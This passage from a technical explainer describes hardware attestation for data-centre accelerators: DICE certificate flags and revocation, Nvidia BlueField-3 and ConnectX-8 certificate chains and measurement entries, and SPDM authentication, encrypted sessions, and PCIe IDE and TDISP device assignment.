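The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the certificate records debug mode but debug mode doesn't affect the CDI, the chip has the same attestation key whether debugging is on or off. Someone with a debugger could read the private key out of memory and use it with a certificate from an earlier, normal boot. That certificate never expires, and it correctly records that debugging was off during that boot.

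Version 1.1 already contains the general rule and repeats it for DiceTcbInfo with a lower-case "must". The 1.3 draft uses capitals, which mark formal requirements in these documents. Google's hidden input doesn't fit a literal reading of the rule, because it feeds the attestation CDI but appears in no certificate.

### Flags, and how the mask separates "off" from "unknown"

The layer that issues a certificate also sets the flags for the layer the certificate describes, so firmware in debug mode can't report its own mode as normal. Both versions define nine flags with a security meaning.

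| Flag | Meaning when set to 1 |
|---|---|
| notConfigured | not set up for normal operation |
| notSecure | insecure |
| recovery | recovering, for example from a failure |
| debug | open to debugging |
| notReplayProtected | vulnerable to replay attacks |
| notIntegrityProtected | vulnerable to unauthorised updates |
| notRuntimeMeasured | no measurement after loading into memory |
| notImmutable | the measured code or state can change |
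| notTcb | the measurements don't cover a trusted computing base |

A tenth flag, fixedWidth, only keeps the field at four bytes, and verifiers ignore it.

For all nine flags 0 is the reassuring value, or at least the unremarkable one. But 0 is also what a lazy implementation would write if it never checked. The flags mask resolves this. It has one bit for each flag, and the verifier reads a flag only if the matching mask bit is 1. For the debug flag, the combinations are:

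| Mask bit | Flag bit | What the verifier may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | debug mode is on |
| 1 | 0 | debug mode is off |
| 0 | 0 or 1 | unknown |
| no mask sent | 1 | debug mode is on |
| no mask sent | 0 | debug mode is off |

The last row deserves some suspicion because a verifier that receives flags without a mask must treat every flag as meaningful. It must therefore read all zeros as a report that none of the nine problems is present, even if the firmware doesn't check for all of them. A cautious verifier could require a mask or ask the vendor which flags the firmware checks.

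Besides setting flags, a chip may report an unusual mode in vendorInfo or load different firmware for that mode, which changes the hash. The previous layer can also withhold the CDI and signal a fault, so the next layer can't derive its usual keys.

### Withdrawing a firmware release

Certificate authorities normally revoke a certificate by publishing its serial number in a revocation list. This works badly when chips issue their own certificates, because two chips may use the same serial numbers and the manufacturer has no obvious way to know which certificates each chip issued at its last boot.

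The Trusted Computing Group lets an entry in the revocation list contain a DiceTcbInfo structure. The verifier then ignores the serial number and rejects any certificate with at least one matching structure. A single entry can therefore revoke a faulty firmware release on every chip whose certificate describes it identically. This doesn't work if the description includes chip-specific data, as vendorInfo can. Embedded authorities are not allowed to sign revocation lists, so a chip can't use one to clear itself or block others.

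The 2020 profiles require an embedded authority's certificate to include the location of its revocation list. The Trusted Computing Group's July 2026 draft only recommends this, so a verifier that relies on the location may not find it in the certificate.

### The six certificate levels of BlueField-3

Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a six-level certificate chain for BlueField-3, a network processor that Nvidia sells for data-centre servers. This chain is separate from that of Nvidia's GPUs.

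| Level | Origin | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| L1–L3 | part of the BlueField-3 image | none listed |
| L4 | installed during production, in write-protected memory | none listed |
| L5 | created at boot, in volatile internal memory | FWID-0: hardware configuration and first mutable code |
| L6 | created at boot, in volatile internal memory | FWID-1: runtime firmware |

L1 to L3 are part of the image, so they are presumably the same on every device with that image, and L4 is the first level that could identify a single device. The device's hardware root of trust and what Nvidia calls "secure privileged code" create L5 and L6 during boot. The private key for L6 signs the device's SPDM measurements. Another machine can fetch all six certificates over SPDM from certificate slot 0, and customers can install their own chains in other slots.

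Both firmware identifiers are 384-bit hashes. If Nvidia patches only the runtime firmware, only FWID-1 changes. A patch to the FMC (formerly called the first mutable code) changes FWID-0. Nvidia shouldn't need to replace L4 in either case, because the device issues the certificates below L4.

FWID-0 covers the hardware configuration and the code in one hash. If the value is unfamiliar, the verifier can't tell from the hash alone whether the code or a setting changed. A list of DiceTcbInfo structures could have reported the two separately, with a debug flag and a security version number for each. On BlueField-3, a verifier has to look for such details outside these two identifiers, for instance in the SPDM measurements.

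### An old structure under a reassigned number

BlueField-3 follows an earlier document, *Implicit Identity Based Device Attestation*, which the Trusted Computing Group dates to March 2018, so it doesn't use DiceTcbInfo. Nvidia places that document's firmware-identifier structure under the extension number 2.23.133.5.4.1. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG OID Registry* (2024) assigns the same number to DiceTcbInfo, cites an attestation specification from May 2020, and notes that the verifier must process the extension. Nvidia acknowledges the mismatch.

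A generic verifier that finds this number will try to decode the extension as DiceTcbInfo, but the extension contains something else. A strict verifier will probably fail to decode it and reject a genuine device. A lenient one might skip the fields it doesn't recognise and, because every DiceTcbInfo field is optional, end up with an empty structure that looks valid. It would then have a valid chain of signatures but no firmware hash to compare. This second failure is more serious because it could let altered firmware through if the verifier's policy doesn't require a hash.

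To avoid both, the verifier's developer must add code for Nvidia's older structure and a rule for when to use it. The Trusted Computing Group makes vendors of such devices responsible for telling verifiers about them and supplying the rule, which might check whether the certificate's issuer field names the vendor. The verifier should apply that rule only to a chain whose signatures it has checked, since anyone can write a company's name into a certificate. Each vendor's variant adds another special case, and handling it depends on that vendor's documentation.

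For these vendors, the Trusted Computing Group defined DiceTcbInfoAlias, which is already in version 1.1. It has the same content as DiceTcbInfo but a different number. A vendor that once used the original number for its own format can put all its standard-conforming certificates under the alias. The verifier then reads the alias as ordinary DiceTcbInfo and applies the special rule only when it sees the original number together with that vendor's distinguishing mark. Vendors without this history should keep using the original number. The verifier still needs the special rule for certificates in the old format, including those from any BlueField-3 that still issues them.

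## How SPDM authenticates a device and reads its measurements

Anyone who has seen a chip's certificates can copy them, so a fake device could present a genuine certificate chain. To prove its identity, the chip must also show that it holds the matching private key. In SPDM, another machine sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with that key. The chip can then report its measurements and sign those too.

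In SPDM, a machine called the requester sends requests to a device called the responder, which answers them. In an AI server, the requester could be the baseboard management controller (BMC), and the responder could be a ConnectX-8, one of Nvidia's network chips. A full exchange has seven requests.

| Request | Response | What the requester gets |
|---|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | VERSION | the SPDM versions the device supports |
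| GET_CAPABILITIES | CAPABILITIES | the device's features and limits |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS | ALGORITHMS | the device's choice of algorithms |
| GET_DIGESTS | DIGESTS | a hash of each certificate chain on the device |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | CERTIFICATE | one certificate chain |
| CHALLENGE | CHALLENGE_AUTH | a signature that proves possession of the private key |
| GET_MEASUREMENTS | MEASUREMENTS | measurements, with a signature if the requester wants one |

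The details below follow SPDM 1.4 unless stated otherwise. Nvidia introduced attestation in ConnectX-8 and related networking chips using SPDM 1.1, which DMTF released in August 2020. Version 1.1 has the same seven requests.

### Agreeing on a version, features and algorithms

The requester always sends GET_VERSION in the version 1.0 format, which every device must understand. The device replies with the versions it supports, and the requester should choose the newest one both support. The requester indicates its choice by putting that version number in its next request.

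GET_VERSION also restarts the connection. The device discards what it has stored from the requester's earlier messages and ends any encrypted sessions between them. If new firmware takes effect while the device is running, the device must reject or ignore requests outside a session until the requester sends GET_VERSION again. This prevents the requester from unknowingly combining answers from before and after the update.

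The requester sends GET_CAPABILITIES to describe its features and message-size limits, and the device replies with its own. The requester should check that the device can supply certificates (CERT_CAP), answer a challenge (CHAL_CAP) and report measurements (MEAS_CAP). MEAS_CAP is 0 if the device can't report measurements, 1 if it can only send them unsigned and 2 if it can sign them. Nvidia's *SPDM DSP0274* (2025), part of the documentation for its networking chips, lists all three features, with MEAS_CAP at 2.

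A device with the MEAS_FRESH_CAP flag recalculates its measurements whenever the requester asks. A device without it may return values it calculated at its last reset. A nonce shows that the signature is new, but the signed measurements may still be old. Nvidia's list doesn't include this flag, so a requester that wants fresh values from these chips apparently has to reset them first. DMTF doesn't specify how to do the reset.

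The device also reports how long it needs for cryptographic work, as a power of two in microseconds, so an exponent of 20 means about one second. If a signature takes longer, the device returns an error with a suggested waiting time, and the requester requests the signature again later.

In NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, the requester lists the algorithms it supports for each job, such as hashing or signing, and the device picks one for each. DMTF sets no rule for this choice, so a device may pick the weaker of two listed algorithms. The requester should list only algorithms it would accept, and check that the device picked from that list. Nvidia's chips use SHA-384 for hashing and the P-384 elliptic curve for signatures.

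The choice of signature algorithm also affects message size. A P-384 signature is 96 bytes, the largest ML-DSA signature is 4,627 bytes and the largest SLH-DSA signature is 49,856 bytes. A device only has to be able to receive 42 bytes at a time, so small devices may have to exchange post-quantum signatures in many pieces.

The device hasn't signed anything yet, so an attacker who controls the connection could have altered any of these six messages without either side knowing.

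### Certificate slots

A device keeps its certificate chains in slots numbered 0 to 7. Slot 0 is the default and must contain a valid chain before the device leaves a trusted environment such as the factory. Server makers and owners can fill the others. According to DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), a device that supports several signature algorithms can have up to eight slots for each algorithm.

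GET_DIGESTS returns a hash of the certificate chain in each filled slot. If the requester has saved a chain with the same hash, it can skip the download. Otherwise it sends GET_CERTIFICATE with a slot number and the range of bytes it wants. A device with a 2,048-byte buffer would send a 2,560-byte chain in two parts.

The requester then checks the signatures in the chain. The device includes a hash of the manufacturer's root certificate with the chain, but a fake device could include one too. The requester therefore has to compare the hash with that of a root certificate it already trusts.

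SPDM can use DICE at this step because the slot can hold a DICE certificate chain. DMTF calls this the alias certificate model. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Certificates* describes such a chain in slot 0, with the same division between image, factory and boot as on BlueField-3.

A firmware update changes a device's DICE certificate chain, so the requester has to download the chain again. Even without an update, the hash in DIGESTS may change at every boot if the chip re-signs its certificates with an algorithm that adds random data to each signature. DMTF leaves it to the device maker to avoid this.

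DMTF added the alias model in version 1.2, but Nvidia's networking chips use version 1.1. A requester that communicates with a ConnectX-8 therefore can't rely on the newer version's flag for this model. Its developers have to learn from Nvidia's documentation that the chip issues some of the certificates itself.

An owner who wants an LDevID, the local identity described earlier, can put its certificate chain in another slot. The chains in all slots must end in the same key unless the device supports several keys for one algorithm, a feature added in version 1.3. The owner's chain therefore links the same attestation key to the owner's root certificate instead of Nvidia's.

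ConnectX-8 allows customer certificate chains in its other slots, but Nvidia's list of supported SPDM commands doesn't include one for installing them, so an owner must use some other interface. Some Nvidia products instead rely on an external root of trust, a separate chip that attests on another device's behalf. Nvidia's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026) allows only certificates from Nvidia on these chips.

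### The challenge and the transcript

The requester now has a valid certificate chain, but the device could have copied it from another device. To check, the requester sends CHALLENGE with a slot number and a 32-byte nonce. The device replies with a hash of the chain in that slot, its own 32-byte nonce and a signature.

The signature covers more than the nonces. The device signs a hash of the transcript, which consists of the messages so far, joined in order. For a full exchange, the transcript is

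M = VCA ‖ GET_DIGESTS ‖ DIGESTS ‖ GET_CERTIFICATE ‖ CERTIFICATE ‖ CHALLENGE ‖ CHALLENGE_AUTH

VCA stands for the six messages about versions, capabilities and algorithms. CHALLENGE_AUTH goes in without its signature, which doesn't exist yet. The signature is then

signature = Sign(private key, H(M))

Version 1.4 of DMTF's *SPDM Specification* also combines the hash with a label before signing, "challenge_auth signing" for challenge responses and "measurements signing" for measurements. This prevents a signature made for one purpose from passing as a signature for the other. In version 1.1, the formula for checking measurement signatures uses only the hash.

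The device and the requester each build M from the messages they sent and received. The requester checks the signature against its own copy of M, using the public key from the last certificate in the chain. It also checks that the reply identifies the right slot and chain.

The requester's nonce prevents the replay attack described earlier. The device's nonce prevents a malicious requester from dictating exactly what the device signs.

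A requester that has saved the certificates can go straight to CHALLENGE after the negotiation. M then leaves out the skipped messages, and the chain hash in the reply shows which certificates apply. Some devices save the negotiation across a reset. The requester can then skip the negotiation requests too, but both sides must still include the saved VCA messages in M.

The requester can also ask for a summary hash in the reply, covering either all the device's measurements or only those of its trusted computing base. A change in this hash shows that some measurement has changed, but not which one.

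### How the signature exposes a forced downgrade

Suppose a requester offers two signature algorithms, P-384 and the older RSA-2048. An attacker on the connection deletes P-384 from the list, hoping RSA-2048 will be easier to attack. The device receives only RSA-2048, so it chooses that.

The requester can't tell from this choice that anything is wrong, since it did offer RSA-2048. But its copy of M contains both algorithms while the device's copy contains only one, so the hashes differ and the device's signature fails the requester's check. The check also fails if the attacker removes newer SPDM versions from the device's VERSION response.

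This protection fails if the attacker forces the two sides to use an algorithm whose signatures the attacker can forge during the exchange. The attacker could then sign the requester's copy of M. This is another reason for a requester not to offer algorithms it considers broken. A requester that never asks for a signature has no protection from downgrades.

### Signed and unsigned measurements

The requester uses GET_MEASUREMENTS to request one measurement by its index, all of them, or just the number available. If it also requests a signature, it sends a new nonce and the number of the slot whose key the device should sign with.

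Without a signature, anyone who controls the connection can change the values. Unsigned measurements may be good enough for an inventory on a trusted connection, but they prove nothing to a remote customer. Signing takes time, however, so DMTF recommends covering several requests with one signature. Both sides keep a separate measurement log for this:

L = VCA ‖ request₁ ‖ response₁ ‖ … ‖ requestₙ ‖ responseₙ

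The requester asks for a signature only in the last request, and the device signs the hash of the whole log, leaving out the signature field. For example, a BMC could request entries 12, 14 and 15 without signatures and then entry 16 with a signature that covers all four.

If the BMC sent GET_DIGESTS after entry 14, both sides would clear the log. The final signature would then cover only entries 15 and 16, and the BMC would have no proof that entries 12 and 14 were genuine. DMTF therefore advises requesters not to use any measurement until they have checked the signature over it. A measurement can also change between the first request and the last, so the signed response has a field where the device can report any change it detected.

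GET_MEASUREMENTS clears the challenge transcript M, so if the requester sends it before CHALLENGE, the CHALLENGE signature won't cover the earlier certificate messages. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), a paper on using SPDM in a PC's start-up firmware, notes that the standard allows this order but discourages it.

The requester may also be collecting evidence for a verifier elsewhere. If a BMC does this for a customer, the customer should choose the nonce, because a nonce the BMC chose would only show the BMC that the signature is new. The BMC also has to forward the messages in L, which the customer needs to check the signature.

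### Inside a measurement block

The device returns each measurement in a block. The table below shows the block's fields and their values for entry 12 on ConnectX-8, taken from Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements*.

| Field | Size | Entry 12 on ConnectX-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | 1 byte | 12 |
| MeasurementSpecification | 1 byte | 0x01, meaning DMTF's format |
| MeasurementSize | 2 bytes | 67, the size of the three fields below |
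| DMTFSpecMeasurementValueType | 1 byte | 0x02, a hash of hardware configuration |
| DMTFSpecMeasurementValueSize | 2 bytes | 64 |
| DMTFSpecMeasurementValue | 64 bytes here | the SHA-512 hash |

The top bit of the type byte is 0 for a hash and 1 for a raw value. The other seven bits give the kind of measurement.

| Code | What the measurement describes |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchangeable ROM |
| 1 | firmware that can change |
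| 2 | hardware configuration |
| 3 | firmware configuration |
| 4 | a manifest in the vendor's own form |
| 5 | device mode and debugging |
| 6 | firmware version |
| 7 | security version number |
| 8 | a running hash, built like a TPM register |
| 9 | information with no bearing on security |
| 10 | a manifest that names the body defining its format |

0x02 means a hash of hardware configuration, and 0x83 means a raw value for firmware configuration (0x80 for "raw" plus 3). A manifest normally describes what the device's other entries contain.

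The requester can state whether it prefers measurements as hashes or raw values. The device may return a hash anyway if the raw data is confidential or too large, and it may return a raw value where a hash would make no sense. Raw values are often more useful to a verifier. For example, a verifier can check that a raw version number is at least 7, but it can only compare a hash of that number with hashes it already knows.

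### Reading the entries for ConnectX-8

Nvidia's table for ConnectX-8 has had at least three versions, and the entries below come from version 1.3.0. The last column shows whether Nvidia publishes a reference value in CoRIM, a compact IETF format for such values.

| Index | Type | Content | Reference value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0x83 | security version number of the platform firmware | yes |
| 11 | 0x01 | hash of the network firmware | yes |
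| 12 | 0x02 | hash of the hardware configuration | yes |
| 13 | 0x02 | hash of the "instance-based" hardware configuration | no |
| 14 | 0x83 | debug-token status | yes, with all bits 0 |
| 15 | 0x81 | firmware identifier FWID-0 | yes |
| 16 | 0x81 | firmware identifier FWID-1 | yes |
| 18 | 0x83 | minimum security version numbers | no |
| 50 | 0x83 | debug-token configuration | no |

Twenty entries in this version contain data, and 17 of them have reference values. The exceptions are 13, 18 and 50.

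**Hardware configuration.** A verifier can compare entry 12 directly with the CoRIM file, but not entry 13, which presumably differs from chip to chip. An owner could record entry 13 when a chip arrives and check for later changes, though that wouldn't show whether the first value was right.

**Debug tokens.** A debug token unlocks a support or debugging feature on the chip. Entry 14 has two bits for each of three kinds of token. The first bit shows whether someone has applied the token since the last reset, and the second shows whether the token is in use now. For the customer-support and debug-firmware tokens, some possible values are:

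| Entry 14 | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | nobody has applied a token since the last reset |
| 1 | someone applied a customer-support token, but it isn't in use now |
| 3 | someone applied a customer-support token, and it is in use |
| 12 | someone applied a debug-firmware token, and it is in use |

The reference value is 0, so any other value fails a strict comparison. Removing a token before the check doesn't restore the value to 0. A reset presumably does, so a verifier can't learn anything about earlier boots from a value of 0.

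Entry 50 gives more detail about the tokens, including a nonce and an identifier for the individual chip. Nvidia couldn't publish one reference value for this entry because its contents differ on every chip.

Entry 18 contains the minimum security version numbers for three pieces of firmware. An owner can use these to judge how far back someone could downgrade the chip's firmware. Nvidia publishes no reference values for them, so the owner has to decide what minimum to require.

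Entry 15 should equal the firmware identifier in the L5 certificate, and entry 16 should equal the one in the L6 certificate. Both are SHA-384 hashes, but their type byte marks them as raw values, probably because of their length. DMTF's format requires a value marked as a hash to be as long as the output of the measurement hash algorithm, which is 64 bytes on this chip, and a SHA-384 hash is only 48 bytes.

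If FWID-0 covers both hardware configuration and code on ConnectX-8, as it does on BlueField-3, entry 12 can help explain an unfamiliar FWID-0 value. If entry 12 matches its reference value but FWID-0 doesn't, the code is more likely the cause.

### Why the verifier should check the certificates first

On a DICE chip, the firmware that reports the measurements may be the same firmware a verifier is checking. In the earlier three-layer example, the main firmware holds the attestation key, so malicious main firmware could copy the approved values from a CoRIM file into its SPDM response and sign them. The response would still have the correct nonce and a valid signature.

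However, the malicious firmware can't change its own certificate, because the bootloader signed that certificate with a key the firmware never receives. So the response would contain the approved FWID, but the certificate would contain the hash of the malicious firmware.

A verifier should therefore first compare the firmware identifiers in the certificates with the reference values. It has reason to trust the SPDM measurements only if those identifiers match. A verifier that checks only the SPDM entries could accept malicious firmware. After the identifiers match, the verifier can compare entries 15 and 16 with the certificates to catch a mismatched chain or a fault. Nvidia says the two sets of identifiers should agree, but its measurement table doesn't specify which code on the chip fills in the entries.

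A chip that signs with a fixed key from the factory lacks this safeguard, because its key and certificate stay the same whatever firmware it runs. If the firmware can use the key freely, a compromised version can sign false measurements, and the verifier can't detect this from the certificate. The manufacturer has to protect the key and the measurements in a separate part of the chip, and the verifier has to trust that this protection works.

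### What a valid answer proves

A customer who supplies the nonce can check the certificate chain, the firmware identifiers, the signature and the measurements. If all the checks succeed, the customer knows that a key certified by Nvidia signed these values after the customer chose the nonce, and that nobody altered the messages the signature covers. If the key also hasn't leaked and the earlier boot stages worked correctly, the chip started the approved firmware.

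The customer doesn't know where the chip is, so a dishonest provider could forward the challenge to a genuine chip in another machine and return its response. An encrypted session, which the next section covers, makes this harder to exploit because the signature also covers the session's key exchange.

A chip with vulnerable old firmware can sign its measurements and complete the whole SPDM exchange without an error, so the verifier still needs reference values to judge whether the measurements are acceptable. Nvidia supplies these values for its networking products, along with the certificates used to authenticate the chips.

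### What DMTF leaves to the vendor

A device can comply with SPDM without supporting attestation. DMTF requires every device to answer GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, but support for certificates, challenges and measurements is optional. A buyer who needs attestation should therefore check which capabilities a chip reports.

DMTF lets the manufacturer decide how to generate and install device keys, though it strongly recommends a unique key for each device. It doesn't set a format for firmware version numbers, the firmware identifiers in alias certificates, or the contents of manifests.

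The largest gap for a verifier is that SPDM doesn't define what most measurement indices mean. Vendors can use indices 1 to 239 for anything. DMTF reserves 240 to 254 but has assigned only 253, for a manifest, and 254, for the device mode.

Entry 254 has a common definition, with standard bits for normal operation, recovery and other modes, and for debugging that could expose or change the device's secrets. It can also record whether such debugging has been active at any time since the device left manufacturing. That record would survive the reset that presumably clears Nvidia's entry 14. A second set of bits shows which states the device can report, much like the flags mask in DICE. Nvidia's table for ConnectX-8 doesn't include entry 254, so a general-purpose verifier that checked that entry for the debug status wouldn't find it.

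The type codes help a verifier only a little. ConnectX-8 reports its security version numbers under code 3, for firmware configuration, although SPDM 1.4 has code 7 for them. It reports its vendor and device numbers under code 1, for firmware. Hardware that follows an older version of SPDM may have had fewer codes available, but a verifier still can't find these values by type.

The meaning of an index can also change on a single chip. In version 1.1.0 of the ConnectX-8 table, entry 18 contained a list of device identifiers. In version 1.2.0 it was a placeholder, and in version 1.3.0 it contained the minimum security version numbers. Entry 14 was a placeholder in version 1.1.0, with all its bits set to 1. Under the later versions, the same value would mean all three kinds of debug token were in use.

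ConnectX-8 reports a version number in entry 1, apparently for the table, so a verifier should read that entry before the others. The verifier also needs to know the exact model, because the tables can differ between models. Nvidia's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* covers a switch chip for NVLink, Nvidia's high-speed connection between GPUs. The first 17 entries in that chip's table have the same meanings as in the current ConnectX-8 table, but entry 18 is still a placeholder.

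Vendor documentation can also contain mistakes. The NVLink 6 table lists entry 50 as 1 byte, but the contents it describes take up 92 bytes, the size listed in the ConnectX-8 table. A developer who relied on the 1-byte figure could write a verifier that rejects a genuine chip.

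## How SPDM sets up encrypted sessions and reaches an accelerator

A customer can use a signed answer to check which firmware a chip started, but the signature doesn't protect what the customer sends next. Someone who controls the connection could wait until the chip passes its checks and then copy the customer's model as it is sent to the chip. Since version 1.1, SPDM has let the two sides agree on encryption keys while the device authenticates itself, and those keys then protect the data that follows.

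### Agreeing on a secret

The requester first negotiates versions, features and algorithms and fetches the device's certificates, as before. It then sends KEY_EXCHANGE instead of CHALLENGE, and the device answers with KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP. To complete the handshake, the requester sends FINISH and the device replies with FINISH_RSP.

The classical method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Both sides use the same public number *g* and large prime *p*. The requester picks a secret *a* and sends *g*ᵃ mod *p*, and the device picks a secret *b* and sends *g*ᵇ mod *p*. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

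(*g*ᵇ)ᵃ = (*g*ᵃ)ᵇ = *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*

An eavesdropper sees both transmitted numbers but can't feasibly compute *g*ᵃᵇ from them. SPDM also supports the elliptic-curve form, which needs only 96 bytes in each direction on the P-384 curve.

The exchange alone doesn't tell the requester who sent *g*ᵇ, so an attacker in the middle could run a separate exchange with each side. To prevent this, the device signs a hash of the transcript

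T = VCA ‖ H(certificate chain) ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE ‖ KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP

where VCA again stands for the six negotiation messages, and the last message goes in without its signature. T contains both temporary public keys, so the signature check fails if anyone replaces one of them. It also contains 32 random bytes from each side, which take the place of the nonces in CHALLENGE.

A dishonest provider can still forward the whole exchange to a genuine chip in another building. But forwarding doesn't reveal *a* or *b*, so the provider can't read the session. If the customer's own software is the requester, only the chip that signed the exchange can decrypt the model, though the customer doesn't know where that chip is.

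KEY_EXCHANGE can also request a summary hash of the device's measurements. One signed reply can then authenticate the device, commit it to those measurements and start the session.

DMTF recommends but doesn't require that both sides generate a new temporary key pair for each exchange. If they do, and delete the old secrets, a thief who later extracts the attestation key can't decrypt recorded sessions. A device that reuses its temporary key weakens this protection.

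### From one secret to the session keys

SPDM derives its keys with HKDF, a standard method built on HMAC. HKDF has two functions: Extract turns a shared secret into a uniform key, and Expand derives further keys from that one, using a different label for each. The two main steps are

handshake secret = Extract(salt, shared secret)

master secret = Extract(Expand(handshake secret, "derived"), 0)

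The salt is a string of zero bytes. The handshake and master secrets then produce four more, one for each direction and phase.

| Secret | Derivation | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| S₀ | Expand(handshake secret, "req hs data" ‖ TH1) | requests up to and including FINISH |
| S₁ | Expand(handshake secret, "rsp hs data" ‖ TH1) | responses up to and including FINISH_RSP |
| S₂ | Expand(master secret, "req app data" ‖ TH2) | later data from the requester |
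| S₃ | Expand(master secret, "rsp app data" ‖ TH2) | later data from the device |

TH1 is the hash of T and the device's signature, and TH2 also covers FINISH and FINISH_RSP. Each label also includes the SPDM version and the length of the output. If an attacker alters a message so that the transcripts differ, the two sides derive different keys and can't read each other's data.

Each of the four secrets yields an encryption key and a starting value for a cipher such as AES-256-GCM, which encrypts the data and detects changes to it.

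Before sending data, each side proves that it has derived the right keys. It computes

HMAC(Expand(S, "finished"), H(transcript so far))

with S₁ for the device and S₀ for the requester. The device normally sends its value in KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP, and the requester sends its own in FINISH. If both sides have declared support for an unencrypted handshake, the device sends its value in FINISH_RSP instead.

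### While the session is open

The requester can send GET_MEASUREMENTS inside the session. Each session has its own measurement log, and messages outside it don't count towards that log.

By default, the device must end the session when a firmware or configuration update that affects its measurements takes effect. The requester can instead let the device decide whether to continue, under a policy that DMTF leaves to the manufacturer. A customer who relies on the original measurements should keep the default. Even then, this rule won't end the session if an attacker takes over the running firmware without changing any measurement.

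Long sessions need new keys, because the cipher must never use the same key and counter value twice. KEY_UPDATE replaces a data secret with Expand(old secret, "traffic upd"), so the two sides don't have to repeat the handshake. If the optional heartbeat is enabled, they end a session after two full heartbeat periods without traffic.

### Authenticating the requester

The steps so far do not authenticate the requester to the device. An owner may want this authentication too, for example to make a device accept certain commands only from the owner's management controller. In that case, the device requests it in KEY_EXCHANGE_RSP, and the requester signs the transcript in FINISH with its own certified key.

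The device may first need the requester's certificates, but as the SPDM responder it can't normally send requests. Instead, the requester asks whether the device has any requests. The device puts its request for certificates inside the reply, and the requester sends the certificates back inside another message.

An older form of mutual authentication, in which the device challenges the requester outside a session, is now deprecated.

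### Sessions from a pre-shared key

Some small devices can't handle certificates or public-key cryptography. SPDM lets them set up a session from a pre-shared key (PSK), a secret that both sides already hold. PSK_EXCHANGE and PSK_FINISH replace the usual messages, and the PSK replaces the Diffie–Hellman secret in the key derivation. Each side sends an HMAC instead of a signature to prove that it knows the PSK.

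DMTF recommends a PSK of at least 256 bits. A device can store several PSKs and use a hint from the requester to select one, or it can derive the PSK from the hint and a built-in secret. DMTF's example of a built-in secret is the unique device secret (UDS). On a DICE chip, where only DICE may read the UDS, the PSK would have to come from a secret derived from the UDS, such as a CDI. A firmware patch could then change the PSK.

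The PSK variant provides less protection. Anyone who later learns the PSK can decrypt recorded sessions, because the other inputs to the keys are sent unencrypted. An attacker can also replay handshakes to a device that can't generate a nonce, but still can't read the data without the keys.

SPDM also does not tie the holder of the PSK to the signer of earlier messages. An attacker could present signed measurements from one chip and then open the session with another. DMTF therefore tells requesters not to use PSK_EXCHANGE after receiving a signed response, unless some other mechanism links the PSK holder to the signer.

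### Two routes to the chip

SPDM defines the messages but not the transport that carries them. In an AI server, the messages can reach an accelerator in-band, through the host's PCI Express (PCIe) connection, or out-of-band, through the baseboard management controller (BMC).

The in-band route uses Data Object Exchange (DOE), a mailbox in the device's PCIe configuration registers. Host software writes an SPDM request into the mailbox and reads the device's response from it. The requester doesn't have to be the software that operates the mailbox. The host can block or alter these messages, but signatures and encrypted sessions let the requester detect changes.

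The out-of-band route uses the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), DMTF's protocol for messages between the parts of a server. MCTP can run over PCIe or a slow management bus such as I²C. The BMC can use this route without the host's operating system, so an operator can check an accelerator even if the host has crashed or been compromised.

Administrators normally reach the BMC through Redfish, DMTF's web interface for managing servers. Redfish describes each component that supports attestation in a resource called ComponentIntegrity, which can contain the component's certificates and measurements. An administrator can call the resource's SPDMGetSignedMeasurements action with a nonce, a certificate slot and a list of measurement indices. The BMC passes the request to the device and returns the signed result, so the administrator doesn't have to rely on a nonce the BMC chose.

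A tenant usually can't use this route, because access to the BMC would give them control over the whole server. The operator could forward the tenant's nonce and return the evidence, which would authenticate the chip but wouldn't give the tenant an encrypted session with it.

### Encrypting the PCIe link

Three PCIe features build on SPDM. Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA) defines how to use SPDM to authenticate a PCIe device and read its measurements. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects the traffic between the device and the processor. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a confidential virtual machine accept a device as trusted. A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an area of a computer that the hardware protects from other software.

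SPDM sessions carry the control messages, while IDE encrypts the much larger flow of data in hardware. The two ends agree on the IDE keys inside an SPDM session. In the design AMD (2023) describes, only the device and the processor's PCIe port have those keys. A PCIe switch between them, or someone probing the wires, has access only to encrypted data and can't change it without detection.

### Attaching a device to a confidential virtual machine

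The processor encrypts a confidential virtual machine's private memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the provider's software that runs the virtual machines. An ordinary GPU can't access this memory either, so the virtual machine has to copy data through a shared "bounce buffer", which slows the transfer. The hypervisor can read that buffer, so the data also needs separate encryption. With TDISP, the virtual machine can check the GPU and then grant it direct access to the private memory.

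AMD's version is called SEV-TIO. It gives the SPDM work to the AMD Secure Processor, a small security processor built into the main chip. The white paper sets out design goals from March 2023, and AMD warns that products may differ from them. Attaching a device works as follows:

1. The host asks the Secure Processor to open an SPDM session with the device and set up IDE. Host software carries the SPDM messages to and from the DOE mailbox, but can't read them once the session is encrypted.
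2. The host chooses an interface on the device for the virtual machine. A device that serves several customers can have one interface for each. The Secure Processor asks the device to lock the interface's configuration.
3. The virtual machine obtains the device's certificate chain, its measurements and a report on the interface. The report lets it check whether the hypervisor has connected the device's registers correctly, for instance without gaps or registers from another device.
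4. If the virtual machine accepts the evidence, it asks the Secure Processor to open its private memory to the device. The interface can then start work.

The lock keeps the host from presenting one configuration for inspection and switching to another afterwards. TDISP enforces it with four states.

| State | Configuration | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unlocked | the host can change it | none |
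| Locked | security settings are frozen | none |
| Run | security settings are frozen | allowed, within the limits the virtual machine sets |
| Error | the device has detected a security problem | the virtual machine can no longer rely on the interface |

If the host tries to change a frozen setting, the device either ignores the change or enters the Error state. The device must erase any data left by the virtual machine before returning an interface to Unlocked. The host can remove a device at any time, so TDISP doesn't guarantee that a customer can keep using it.

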